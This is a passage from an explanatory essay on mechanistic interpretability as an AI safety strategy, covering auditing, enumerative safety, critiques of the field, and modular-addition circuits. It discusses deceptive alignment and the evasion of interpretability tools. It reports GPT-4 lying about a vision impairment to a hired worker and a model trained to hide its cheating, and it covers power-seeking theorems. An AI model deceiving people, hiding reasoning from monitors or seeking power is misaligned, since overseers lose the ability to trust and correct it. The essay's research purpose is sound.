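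Anthropic still saw a place for theory and expected good experiments to improve it. It also conceded, as Soares might have, that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. In the optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are nearly sufficient. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and safety researchers can help most by gathering evidence of this and raising the alarm. Anthropic hoped to make the most difference in the intermediate scenarios, and thought interpretability might be the most promising approach in the harder of these.

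If other safety methods produce a model that passes even tests designed to tempt it into misbehaving, the model could be safe or deceptively aligned, since either kind would be expected to pass. Anthropic judged that telling the two apart was "nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability". It accepted the theorists' premise that behaviour can't distinguish them, but unlike the theorists it expected that researchers could learn to recognise the relevant mechanism by studying networks. Anthropic called this "a big, risky bet" and said it would change direction if other work looked more promising.

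### Auditing a finished model

Recognising a dangerous mechanism would help only if someone could act on it. Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) lists nineteen ways the research might reduce existential risk. Nanda had a small discussion group rate them based on quick impressions. The group gave its highest rating to the fairly modest claim that seeing why a model misbehaves would speed up other alignment research, followed by auditing for deception and then auditing in general. The following year, Charbel-Raphaël argued against almost the whole list.

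In an audit, researchers look inside a model after training and before release. If they find that it has learned something dangerous, they discard it and train another. Hubinger reports that Olah considered this second chance the most important benefit of interpretability. To measure progress, Olah's team at OpenAI used an auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher must then study the network's internals to work out what changed, without looking at its mistakes.

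Checking a model for deception requires less understanding than auditing it fully. Nanda thought researchers might be able to do it by examining random parts of a model, even if they never understood the rest. Training gives a model feedback on its outputs but not on how it represents its thoughts, so a model could learn to behave flawlessly while its deception remained easy to see in its internals. Nanda compared the model to a person whose mind is being read by sophisticated aliens. Even if the person knew about the aliens, they would have no idea how to think a deceptive thought that the aliens' instruments would miss.

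Others in the group thought a model might hide deception more easily than this. It could learn to follow stored conclusions without thinking about them. In rare moments of deception it would store conclusions that lead to harm later, and when it acted on them there would be no deceptive thought to detect. An audit could then succeed only if it happened to catch one of those earlier moments.

Anthropic has since tried the auditing game on a language model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams looked for it. More than one team found it, and some made good use of interpretability tools. The exercise is encouraging evidence that investigators can find a fault when they know there is one, but it can't show how many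 faults they would miss in a model where nobody had planted any. Amodei also says the company aims to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

### Enumerating the features

An audit of selected circuits may find a problem, but it can't establish that there are none. Olah's most ambitious goal is to support claims such as "this model will never lie to us". Machine learning usually deals in averages of the form

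$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[L(x)]$$

where $D$ is the distribution of inputs and $L(x)$ is the model's error on input $x$. "Never" is a claim about every possible $x$, including inputs unlike any in $D$. Nobody can test them all. But if researchers had a complete list of the model's features, they could go through the features instead. Whatever the model computed on an unforeseen input, it would have to compute using something on the list. This is the idea behind enumerative safety, in which researchers list all of a model's features and check them for danger.

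Finding a deception feature in the list would prove little, because a model needs some representation of lying to follow the plot of a spy novel. Researchers would have to show that such features play no part in the circuits that determine what the model tells its user. They would need to know the circuits as well as the features, and to recognise which circuits matter.

Superposition is the first obstacle, because when features share neurons, listing the neurons does not identify the features. Olah wrote that the plan would require solving both superposition and the problem of scale, and called it vague and highly speculative. Anthropic later used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On that estimate, a list of 30 million features is at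 most three per cent complete, which makes it useful for finding things in a model but not for showing that the model never does something.

The plan also assumes that a complete list of features exists. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) challenges this assumption, arguing that networks may well represent many things as features and still do things that can't be broken down into features. If so, better tools would find more features but could not complete the list.

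### Learning from a model without deploying it

Microscope AI would avoid some of the danger by never letting the model act. Researchers would train a network to predict some body of data, study its internals to find out what it had learned, and then use that knowledge to make decisions themselves. In Hubinger's example, people would have an interface to all the linguistic knowledge stored in Google Translate's weights, instead of asking it for translations.

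Olah liked microscope AI because the AI safety community seemed to have accepted too readily that someone had to build agents, systems that act in pursuit of goals. But he thought microscopes probably couldn't compete with agents, because a person has to understand each discovery before using it, while an agent can act at once. Hubinger suggested that the leading group of AI developers might manage with microscopes for some time if it were far enough ahead. Nanda's group ranked microscope AI seventeenth of the nineteen arguments, and AI companies have since put a great deal of effort into agents.

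A more limited version may still be useful in science. Networks can find patterns in DNA and protein data that biologists can't easily interpret, and Amodei mentions early research in which interpretability helped explain them. This use doesn't reduce the danger from agents, but it fits the original idea of learning from a model by looking inside it.

### Feedback on the reasoning

People who rate a model's answers can reward only what they see, and a right answer can come from a wrong method. Olah and others wanted to use good interpretability tools in training so that raters could also reward a model for reaching its answer in an acceptable way. For example, raters might penalise a model that represents a statement as false but makes it anyway because the user would like to hear it. Olah and co-authors had already acknowledged in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) that a model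 might learn to fool such tools.

Nanda's list separates human feedback on reasoning from a stronger proposal to build an interpretability tool directly into the training loss. In the ambitious version, the tool is so good that training can't produce a model that evades it. In the less ambitious version, evasion is possible but difficult enough that training usually produces an honest model instead.

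The discussion group disagreed about whether to use interpretability tools in training. Nanda doubted that any tool would keep working under the pressure of training, and preferred to save the tools for audits. The others were more optimistic. They granted that a sophisticated deceptive model could fool the tool, but argued that gradient descent would have to produce an unsophisticated one first, and that catching it would prevent the sophisticated one from developing.

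This is a reasonable answer to Yudkowsky's point 27, but it depends heavily on when the penalty is introduced. The OpenAI model that learned to stop mentioning its cheating had already learned a rewarding strategy. A penalty that applies before the model learns any such strategy might work better. It would also have to catch the first crude form of deception every time, since training can reinforce and develop any deception it misses.

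### How the shift happened

By 2023, these arguments had become easier to act on because there were capable language models to study. That March, OpenAI reported that during a test GPT-4 had claimed to have a vision impairment to get a hired worker to solve a captcha for it. Researchers could now study deception by a language model, though as far as anyone knew GPT-4 was not a mesa-optimizer. Anthropic argued that safety research needed models near the frontier, because large models differ in kind from small ones and some dangers might appear only near the frontier. It acknowledged that this gave safety researchers a reason to build the systems they worried about.

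Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from advanced AI, had already invited proposals in October 2021 for projects of up to $1 million over two years. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* listed interpretability as one of four research directions, alongside forecasting risks, improving human feedback, and making AI truthful. By April 2022 the foundation had recommended about $14.5 million in grants for the whole call, according to *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, though another version of that page gives $15.7 million. The call funded established academics as well as newcomers. The interpretability recipients the foundation named were all at universities, including David Bau at Northeastern and Roger Grosse at Toronto.

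Many newcomers entered the field through MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which pairs them with experienced researchers for a few months. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, reports that 461 people applied that summer and 60 took part in the main research phase. About a fifth of the final projects involved mechanistic interpretability, and a third involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do. The mentors included interpretability researchers, such as Nanda and Lee Sharkey, and theorists, such as Hubinger and Wentworth.

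The following winter, 52% of presentations involved interpretability of some kind, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. This category is broader than mechanistic interpretability, so the two figures don't show that mechanistic interpretability's share more than doubled. The organisers still thought interpretability had become too dominant and planned to reduce its share. They estimated that AI safety had about 500 technical researchers in total, so a programme with some 60 places could influence what the field worked on.

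Publishing on forums suited people changing fields, because they could post a result within days and get comments from the researchers they hoped to work with. But it left them without the papers that employers and universities look for. At the end of the summer programme, 75% of scholars considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment. Members of the community began publishing conference papers in 2023. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, January 2025).

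### From power-seeking theorems to a maze

Alex Turner, another of the MATS mentors, made the move from theory to experiment personally. In December 2019 Turner posted mathematical results on why agents with very different goals might all seek power, and a conference paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, followed in 2021. A small example gives the idea. An agent can go left, where the only outcome is that someone switches it off, or right, where it can choose among $n$ other outcomes. Suppose that each outcome has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that the agent does best by going right is

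$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

With three outcomes on the right, this is 75%. Turner and colleagues proved more general versions of this result for environments in which one choice keeps more options open than another. For most reward functions, the optimal policy keeps more options open, and a switched-off agent has very few options.

The theorems describe agents that are optimal for some reward function, and training may not produce such an agent. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the trained network need not end up pursuing reward. On this view, knowing the reward function isn't enough to know what the network pursues, so researchers have to examine the network itself. In early 2023 Turner and a group of collaborators examined a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes, and tried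 to redirect it by changing its activations. They posted the work on a forum in March and released a paper in October.

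## The case for judging by use

Turner's group could tell whether an intervention on the maze network had worked by watching where the agent went. Few interpretability results in early 2023 had such a clear test. Most explained how a network did something, and readers had to decide whether they found the explanation convincing. Some critics within AI safety argued that researchers should judge interpretability by what it lets people do.

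### An engineer's complaints

Stephen Casper made this case in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), a series of twelve forum posts that began in February. Casper, a doctoral student at MIT who worked on interpretability, called research in the field "not very productive". One database already listed 5,199 interpretability papers, but engineers rarely used the tools. Casper accepted that some exploratory work is necessary. In a May interview with Daniel Filan, Casper said he wanted more practical work because powerful AI might arrive soon, most interpretability research in AI safety was already exploratory, and practical use gives a clearer sign of whether a field is making progress.

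Casper's example of a proper test starts with a researcher who generates an image to excite a neuron and sees something like a dog. "Dog neuron" is then only a hypothesis. It becomes more plausible if the neuron also responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs, but the neuron could still be doing something more complicated. Casper is satisfied if deleting the neuron leaves the network unable to recognise dogs, even in unfamiliar kinds of picture, but able to do everything else as well as before.

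To see how often researchers go this far, Casper read every paper with "interpretability" in its title that was accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. There were four, and Casper judged that none connected its method to anything of practical value. This is a tiny sample, and it includes nothing by the circuits researchers, who did use ablation and whom Casper criticized for other reasons.

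One of Casper's criticisms was that interpretability researchers picked their examples by hand. A large network has so many neurons and connections that some combinations will probably look meaningful by chance. Casper compared the cover image of a 2017 article by Olah and others with random pictures from OpenAI's public library of neuron visualisations, and found the random ones much harder to interpret. He accepted that the later work on curve detectors left little room for doubt about how they function. But if researchers mostly show their best cases, the field will favour methods that work well in the best case, while safety depends more on the average or worst case.

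Another complaint was that the tasks were too simple. A person can write a short program that detects curves or continues a repeated string, so researchers could guess the algorithm and then look for it. Engineers use neural networks for problems where nobody can write the program, and Casper expected the dangerous failures to occur there. Even a well-known study of GPT-2 small covered less than its description suggested. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then gives milk to someone, the model names Mary as the recipient. The researchers explained this as a rule that outputs whichever name isn't repeated. Casper tried a passage in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. The rule gives "Alice", but GPT-2 small correctly answers "Charlie".

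Casper also thought that researchers rarely compared their methods with simpler ones. In 2015, Google's photo app labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Casper imagines two researchers trying to fix this. One traces the neurons responsible and edits them, but then finds that the network labels many gorillas as people. The other notices that the training data contains very few Black people, adds more, and mostly solves the problem. A commenter pointed out that Google's actual solution, still in place in 2018, was to stop the app from labelling anything as a gorilla, but the imagined case still shows why comparing methods with simpler ones matters. Casper and others also built a benchmark, a standard test that compares interpretability tools using faults planted in a network.

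### Why there were so few tools

Casper divides mechanistic interpretability into proposing a hypothesis about what a network computes and checking it. Researchers were getting better at checking hypotheses. Proposing them is much like working out a program from its behaviour or translating it between programming languages, which computer scientists have long known to be hard. On toy tasks, a person can guess the hypothesis. Casper therefore wanted mechanistic interpretability researchers in AI safety to prioritise automating how hypotheses are proposed.

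Filan was more sympathetic to toy problems. He noted that someone can plant a backdoor in a two-layer network so that finding it is as hard as a difficult problem about graphs, even with access to all the weights. Researchers may therefore need networks whose structure makes them easier to understand, and they could use toy problems to learn which structures help. Casper liked this idea and was surprised that the AI safety community did so little work on networks designed to be interpretable, though such networks usually perform somewhat worse.

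In the comments on Casper's first post, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggested a more favourable explanation for the lack of tools. Researchers might have a good plan that was still missing a component. Casper asked for an example, and Nanda and Lawrence Chan both named superposition. Until researchers can separate features that share neurons, they can't properly study circuits in language models with MLPs. This could well explain why useful tools didn't exist yet. But it means the case for the field rests on an argument that researchers can overcome superposition, and early circuits provide little evidence of that.

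### Whether other methods would do better

Casper wanted interpretability researchers to work differently, while Charbel-Raphaël Segerie wanted fewer people to do interpretability at all. In an August 2023 essay against Nanda's list, Segerie argued that for almost any safety purpose, some other method would probably work better, and raised the concern that interpretability could speed up AI development.

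Nanda had suggested that interpretability could help predict future systems, and gave the sudden formation of induction heads as an example. Charbel-Raphaël replied that researchers could see the sudden improvement by measuring prediction error and testing whether the model could copy random tokens, and that interpretability only explained it afterwards. This is true of the discovery, but Olsson and colleagues' explanation also correctly implied which change to the architecture would produce the same improvement in one-layer models.

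Richard Ngo objected to the demand for a stated use. Besides making the comparison with electricity, Ngo asked how Galileo could have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo considered interpretability the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning and thought this was reason enough to pursue it. But the same argument supports some investment in almost any basic science, so it gives little guidance on how much interpretability should get. Ngo agreed that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, an AI safety training programme, were on interpretability.

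### Studying deception from the outside

Charbel-Raphaël was most confident about deception. Researchers learn nothing about whether a model is deceptive by understanding a randomly chosen circuit, such as the one for names in GPT-2 small. The model may not even have a deceptive thought to find. The essay borrows Evan Hubinger's argument that a factory cleaning robot doesn't need a plan for being in a jungle. Similarly, a model might behave well because it has concluded that this is a good way to gain influence while someone is watching, and start planning a betrayal only when it gets the chance.

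Researchers have other ways to study deception. They can put a model in situations that tempt it to deceive, or train a small model to deceive and experiment on it. They can also test whether a model has the abilities that deceptive alignment seems to require, including planning over long periods and knowing that it is a model in training. And they can read what a model writes while it reasons. Charbel-Raphaël expected that the first AI capable of planning a takeover would need to reason in writing to do so. He gave the hypotheses behind this approach about a 60% chance of holding, while Fabien Roger, who had proposed the hypotheses, gave them 20%.

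The first prominent demonstrations of deception did come from prompting and other behavioural tests, as Charbel-Raphaël noted in a later review. But it is much easier to show that some model can deceive than that a particular model doesn't. The theorists were worried about a model that passes every behavioural test, and experiments on models that fail can address that worry only indirectly. Reading a model's reasoning has a weakness too, because training can teach the model not to mention its cheating there, as it did in OpenAI's experiment.

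### Whether a feature can be dangerous

Charbel-Raphaël also rejects enumerative safety, because he considers judging the danger of a single feature a "mis-specified problem". A model might use a feature that responds to pictures of guns, for example, to help someone attack people or to warn people of an attack. Danger depends on how the features combine, just as whether a molecule is poisonous depends on how its atoms are arranged and can't be read from a list of them.

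Some dangerous abilities also consist of useful parts. A model that understands its own situation may represent the date, its location and what its users need, and removing any of these would make it a worse assistant. Part of such an ability can even be outside the model. If a model looks up a recipe and follows it, its weights won't contain the recipe.

This is a strong argument against checking features one by one. It is weaker against studying circuits, because a researcher who traced what the model does with the gun feature would know much more about whether it is dangerous. Olah's plan already included this step. Charbel-Raphaël regarded it as the same plan with circuits in place of features, but that overlooks what a circuit shows about how the model uses a feature. The recipe is still a problem for both versions, since a circuit can show that the model follows instructions without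 showing what the instructions will be.

### New tools and better work

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind answered that interpretability could make other alignment methods better. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides which is right. With good tools, each system could criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments, though Shah wasn't sure how much this would add to ordinary cross-examination. After an incident, researchers could also use interpretability to find out whether a model had been deceptive, had pursued a badly specified goal, or had simply lacked a fact.

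Shah didn't choose projects by working backwards from these uses, because it is hard to predict what tools years of research will produce. But Shah wanted more work on practical tasks, arguing that researchers who misunderstand a model will fail at them. Casper took a similar position. Shah also pointed out that two of Charbel-Raphaël's objections apply to any method for building aligned models: the method might help people build more capable AI, and training against it might teach a model to fool it. If these objections hold, they count against most technical alignment research. Charbel-Raphaël did favour slowing AI development, and observed that a full understanding of atomic bombs hadn't made them safe.

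Abram Demski read the essay while considering whether to work on interpretability and was mostly not dissuaded. Demski thought much of it showed only that existing work was unimpressive, and that the obvious response was to do better work. The plan closest to Demski's own, retargeting the search, got very little criticism. Demski is right that poor results don't refute an aim, although they make success less likely if they continue long enough. Casper told Filan in the interview that people had been making similar promises since about 2017 without remarkable progress.

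### Hubinger's eight levels

The critics needed a target against which to measure how far existing work fell short. Hubinger (2022) had described one in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, which distinguishes best-case understanding of a chosen part of a model (for example, what a particular attention head does) from worst-case understanding of the whole model (for example, whether there is an optimizer anywhere in it).

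| Level | What researchers would be able to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Understand most of the important parts of a trained model |
| 2 | Understand how and why those parts develop in training |
| 3 | Train a model against a tool that reads such parts without making the tool unreliable |
| 4 | Find out whether a property exists anywhere in a non-deceptive model |
| 5 | Find out why training produced that property |
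| 6 | Train a non-deceptive model to have or lack the property throughout |
| 7 | Detect deceptive alignment as it develops, even if the model tries to hide it |
| 8 | Train a deceptive model to stop being deceptive |

Levels 4 and 5 work only on models that aren't deceptive, and researchers at those levels couldn't tell which models those are. Hubinger expected levels 7 and 8 to be extremely hard because the model would be working against the tools. It might not need to know how the tools work. For instance, it could decide to behave well, and not think about deception, until something very unusual happened.

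Charbel-Raphaël wrote that the field had reached only level 2 and that only levels 7 and 8 would help against deception. By Hubinger's definitions, putting the field at level 2 is too generous. Level 1 requires explaining most of the important parts of a large language model, which nobody could do in 2023, although Hubinger did cite the sudden formation of induction heads as progress on level 2. Charbel-Raphaël was also too pessimistic about which levels would help. Hubinger thought level 6 might be enough, because researchers could train a model to lack something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead. This would work only if deception does require the missing ability.

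### How much Greenblatt wanted explained

Greenblatt's reply to Charbel-Raphaël's essay proposed the standard that researchers should be able to pick almost any part of a model at random and explain 90% of the optimization that training applied to it. Roughly, if they replaced the whole model with their explanation of it, the result should work as well as a model trained with 90% of the computation.

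This is much stricter than explaining 90% of the loss, the measure researchers usually report. They replace a part with their explanation of it, or remove it altogether, and calculate

$$\text{loss explained} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{explanation}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a model's error is 1 after one unit of training and halves with each tenfold increase in training, reaching 1/64 after a million units. Suppose also that the error is 1 with everything removed. An explanation that recovers half the loss then has an error of about 0.5, which a model would reach after about ten units, or 0.001% of the training. Recovering 90% of the loss corresponds to about 0.14% of the training. To match a model with 90% of the training, an explanation would have to recover about 99.95% of the loss.

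Greenblatt estimated that the work on curve detectors explained about half the loss, and so probably well under 10% of the optimization. A full explanation of a model with a trillion weights might be at least 100 million words long, or 200,000 pages.

That December, Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) debated the standard in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. One participant estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than about 98% of the loss would perform only as well as GPT-3.5. Much of a language model's success comes from common words and basic grammar, so an explanation could recover 90% and leave out everything that makes a more capable model dangerous. The participants thought that code for a pure induction rule would recover perhaps 10 to 20% of the loss caused by removing an induction head. The best example they discussed was a head in GPT-2 small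 that lowers the probability of repeating certain words. Its explanation recovered 77% of the loss, or 30 to 40% in a more specific version.

Others in the dialogue doubted that 99% was necessary. GPT-4 may differ from GPT-3.5 mainly in a few crucial places, and researchers could study those without explaining everything else. Replacing a part also disturbs the rest of the network, so the test may cause some of the lost performance. Researchers could reduce this problem by retraining the other parts around the explanation. But if the unexplained half contains a different algorithm, the low score correctly indicates that the explanation is missing something important.

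Greenblatt applied the standard only to work that builds up from neurons and circuits, and thought that methods starting from high-level concepts could be useful while falling well short of it. Nanda later moved in a similar direction. According to Rob Wiblin's July 2025 interview, he had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering models and saw mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many. A complete account of a toy network could meet Greenblatt's standard without being useful to an engineer, while a linear probe that reliably detected when a model was lying would pass Casper's test even if nobody could explain the rest of the model.

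## Whether a network can be understood completely: the modular addition experiments

One kind of toy network had arguably already met that standard when Greenblatt proposed it in 2023. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 113 and worked out from the weights and activations how the networks did it. Adding modulo 113 means keeping only the remainder after division by 113, so 50 + 80 = 130 gives 17.

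The input is two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained on 30% of them and tested on the rest. Their main network had one layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and they trained it for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs). They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so weights stay large only if they keep reducing the loss.

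The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs, which means it had memorised the answers. It stayed like this for thousands of epochs, until its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% at around epoch 10,000. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Alethea Power and others first reported it in 2022. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), some people thought it was unique to transformers until it appeared in other networks.

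### Addition on a circle

A clock adds modulo 12 by turning its hand, so three hours after ten o'clock it points to one. The network adds in much the same way, using several circles of 113 positions at once. On the circle with frequency $k$, adding one to a number moves it $k/113$ of a full turn, an angle of $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The computation has four steps.

1. The embedding converts $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, the coordinates of a point on the circle, and does the same for $b$.
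2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the coordinates of the sum. With $\alpha$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for $w_k b$, the angle of the sum is $\alpha+\beta$, or $w_k(a+b)$, and its coordinates are

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

3. For each possible answer $c$, the last matrices compute

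$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

4. The logit for $c$ is a weighted sum of these cosines over the frequencies.

A cosine is never more than 1, and here it equals 1 only if $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113. The right answer therefore gets the highest logit.

Step 2 is the difficult one because it multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, which a fixed matrix can't do. An attention head can do this because it multiplies the values it moves by proportions that also depend on the input. In two of the four heads, both the proportions and the values follow waves of a single frequency, so each head's output contains the products that the formulas need. The other two heads mainly amplify the embedding.

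The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the first circle, 50 lies 22/113 of the way round, because 14 × 50 = 700 leaves a remainder of 22 when divided by 113, and 80 lies 103/113 of the way round. Together they make 125/113, a full turn plus 12/113, which is also the position of 17.

One circle would be enough if the arithmetic were exact, but the answer 25 scores 0.998 on this circle, barely less than the 1 that 17 gets, and a little noise could reverse the order. The other circles separate the two. The table shows this for a few answers to 50 + 80, counting all five frequencies equally, although the network weights them somewhat differently.

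| Answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

### Four lines of evidence

The first clue was periodic structure throughout the network. The embedding substantially used only six of 56 possible frequencies, and five of those mattered in the later stages.

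The weights provided the second line of evidence. The matrix that maps neurons to logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the neurons' activations closely match the sine or cosine of $w_k(a+b)$, as step 2 requires. A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits.

Third, Nanda and colleagues looked at single neurons and found that 433 of the 512 each approximately follow a second-degree polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency.

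The last line of evidence was ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while removing everything but the five reduced it by 70%. The explanation therefore scores slightly above 100% on the loss-explained measure, so what it leaves out is mostly noise.

### What happened before the sudden improvement

Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in performance. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the logits, so it measures how well the general algorithm works without the memorised answers. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing those frequencies, so it measures how well the network can do from memory. The researchers used the two measures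 to divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell, while restricted loss stayed high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training and test loss stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss dropped suddenly and the weights shrank sharply |

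The network was therefore building the general algorithm for about 8,000 epochs while its test performance barely improved. The algorithm fits the training pairs with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Test performance improved only after weight decay had removed most of the memorised solution, which had been interfering with the general algorithm. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the network never generalised. When the researchers trained it on 60% or more of the pairs, it generalised immediately.

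This is a small, clear case of an ability developing where behavioural tests can't detect it, which is what many alignment researchers worry about. But the progress measures couldn't have served as a warning. Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network, and they acknowledged that they couldn't predict when the improvement would come. Someone could track all 56 frequencies from the start, but only if they already knew to track frequencies.

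The algorithm may begin to form earlier than these measures suggest. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied simpler networks, some of which had trained on so many wrong labels that their accuracy was only 0.4%. The researchers used the phases of the waves in the weights to build idealised networks, which reached 95.8% accuracy. Some of that gain must come from the idealisation, since the researchers knew what form the algorithm should take, but the phases came from the weights and had to be right for this to work.

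### Other operations, same family of algorithms

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) tested whether the result was specific to addition. Universality is the idea, already part of Olah's case, that different networks learn similar features and circuits when trained on similar tasks.

They trained networks on seven groups. A group is a set whose elements can combine in pairs and undo one another, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Mathematicians can represent each element $g$ by a matrix $\rho(g)$, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. A network can then multiply the matrices for $a$ and $b$ and score each answer $c$ by

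$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$, and the trace, tr, is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. If $c$ is right, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For addition modulo 113 the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the earlier algorithm is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues reported this algorithm in networks trained on all seven groups. But when they trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the networks varied in which representations they used and how many. The researchers concluded that universality holds in a weak form, meaning that one can predict the family of circuits a network will draw on, but not which ones it will have. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*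 (2026) has since extended the family to an image generator that does modular addition with pictures.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Even on modular addition, networks can learn different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. In some, the researchers fixed the attention so that it always mixed the two numbers equally and couldn't multiply anything. These networks still reached perfect accuracy, but they used a different algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues called the Pizza. They called the earlier one the Clock.

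The Pizza algorithm starts with the same circles, then takes the midpoint between the points for $a$ and $b$, which has the coordinates

$$\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right),\ \sin\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)\right)$$

where $w_k$ is now $2\pi k/59$. The second factor is a direction that depends only on the sum. The first may be negative, which moves the midpoint to the opposite side of the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle. The MLP can treat the two slices alike by taking absolute values, which its neurons do easily. The resulting logit is a sum of terms of the form

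$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

If $a$ and $b$ are almost opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is near the centre and the first factor is close to zero, which makes that circle of little use. The network compensates by combining circles. A Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. But Clock and Pizza networks give the same answers and both have circular embeddings, so they couldn't be distinguished by behavioural tests or by the periodicity that was the first clue in the original work.

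As the researchers gave attention more influence, networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, but many used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had clearly circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the others mostly unexplained. These results are hard to reconcile with Nanda and colleagues' report that every network that trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of their algorithm. However, the two teams used different criteria, and Zhong and colleagues required almost perfect circles.

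### From explanations to proofs

The original explanation also had a gap, because Nanda and colleagues could describe the MLP's inputs and outputs but not how its neurons turned one into the other. An explanation can therefore recover all of a network's performance and still leave an important part of it unexplained.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed a stricter test, which uses an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some value. Ablation and causal scrubbing, a related but more systematic method, instead measure how well the network performs when researchers alter the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Running the network on every possible input also proves a minimum accuracy, but requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof,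 because it shows which inputs the proof can handle together. But the proof has to assume that anything left unexplained lowers accuracy as much as it could.

They tried this on 151 small transformers without MLPs, trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Running all 16.8 million inputs takes about $2^{47}$ operations and gives the true average accuracy, 99.9%. A proof that used part of the explanation needed only $2^{25}$ operations, about four million times fewer, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy. A proof that used the full explanation needed only about $2^{21}$ operations, but guaranteed only about 70%.

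The main obstacle to a proof was small errors with no structure that anyone could describe. They did little harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for them all combining in the worst way, and this allowance grows quickly from one component to the next. Gross and colleagues, whose project ARC had funded, suggested that Christiano's heuristic arguments might avoid the problem because they don't assume the worst.

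Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the test to the MLP in Pizza networks. They found that each neuron responds to a wave with its own shift $\phi$, and that its output weights follow a wave with twice that shift. The sum over the neurons approximates an integral:

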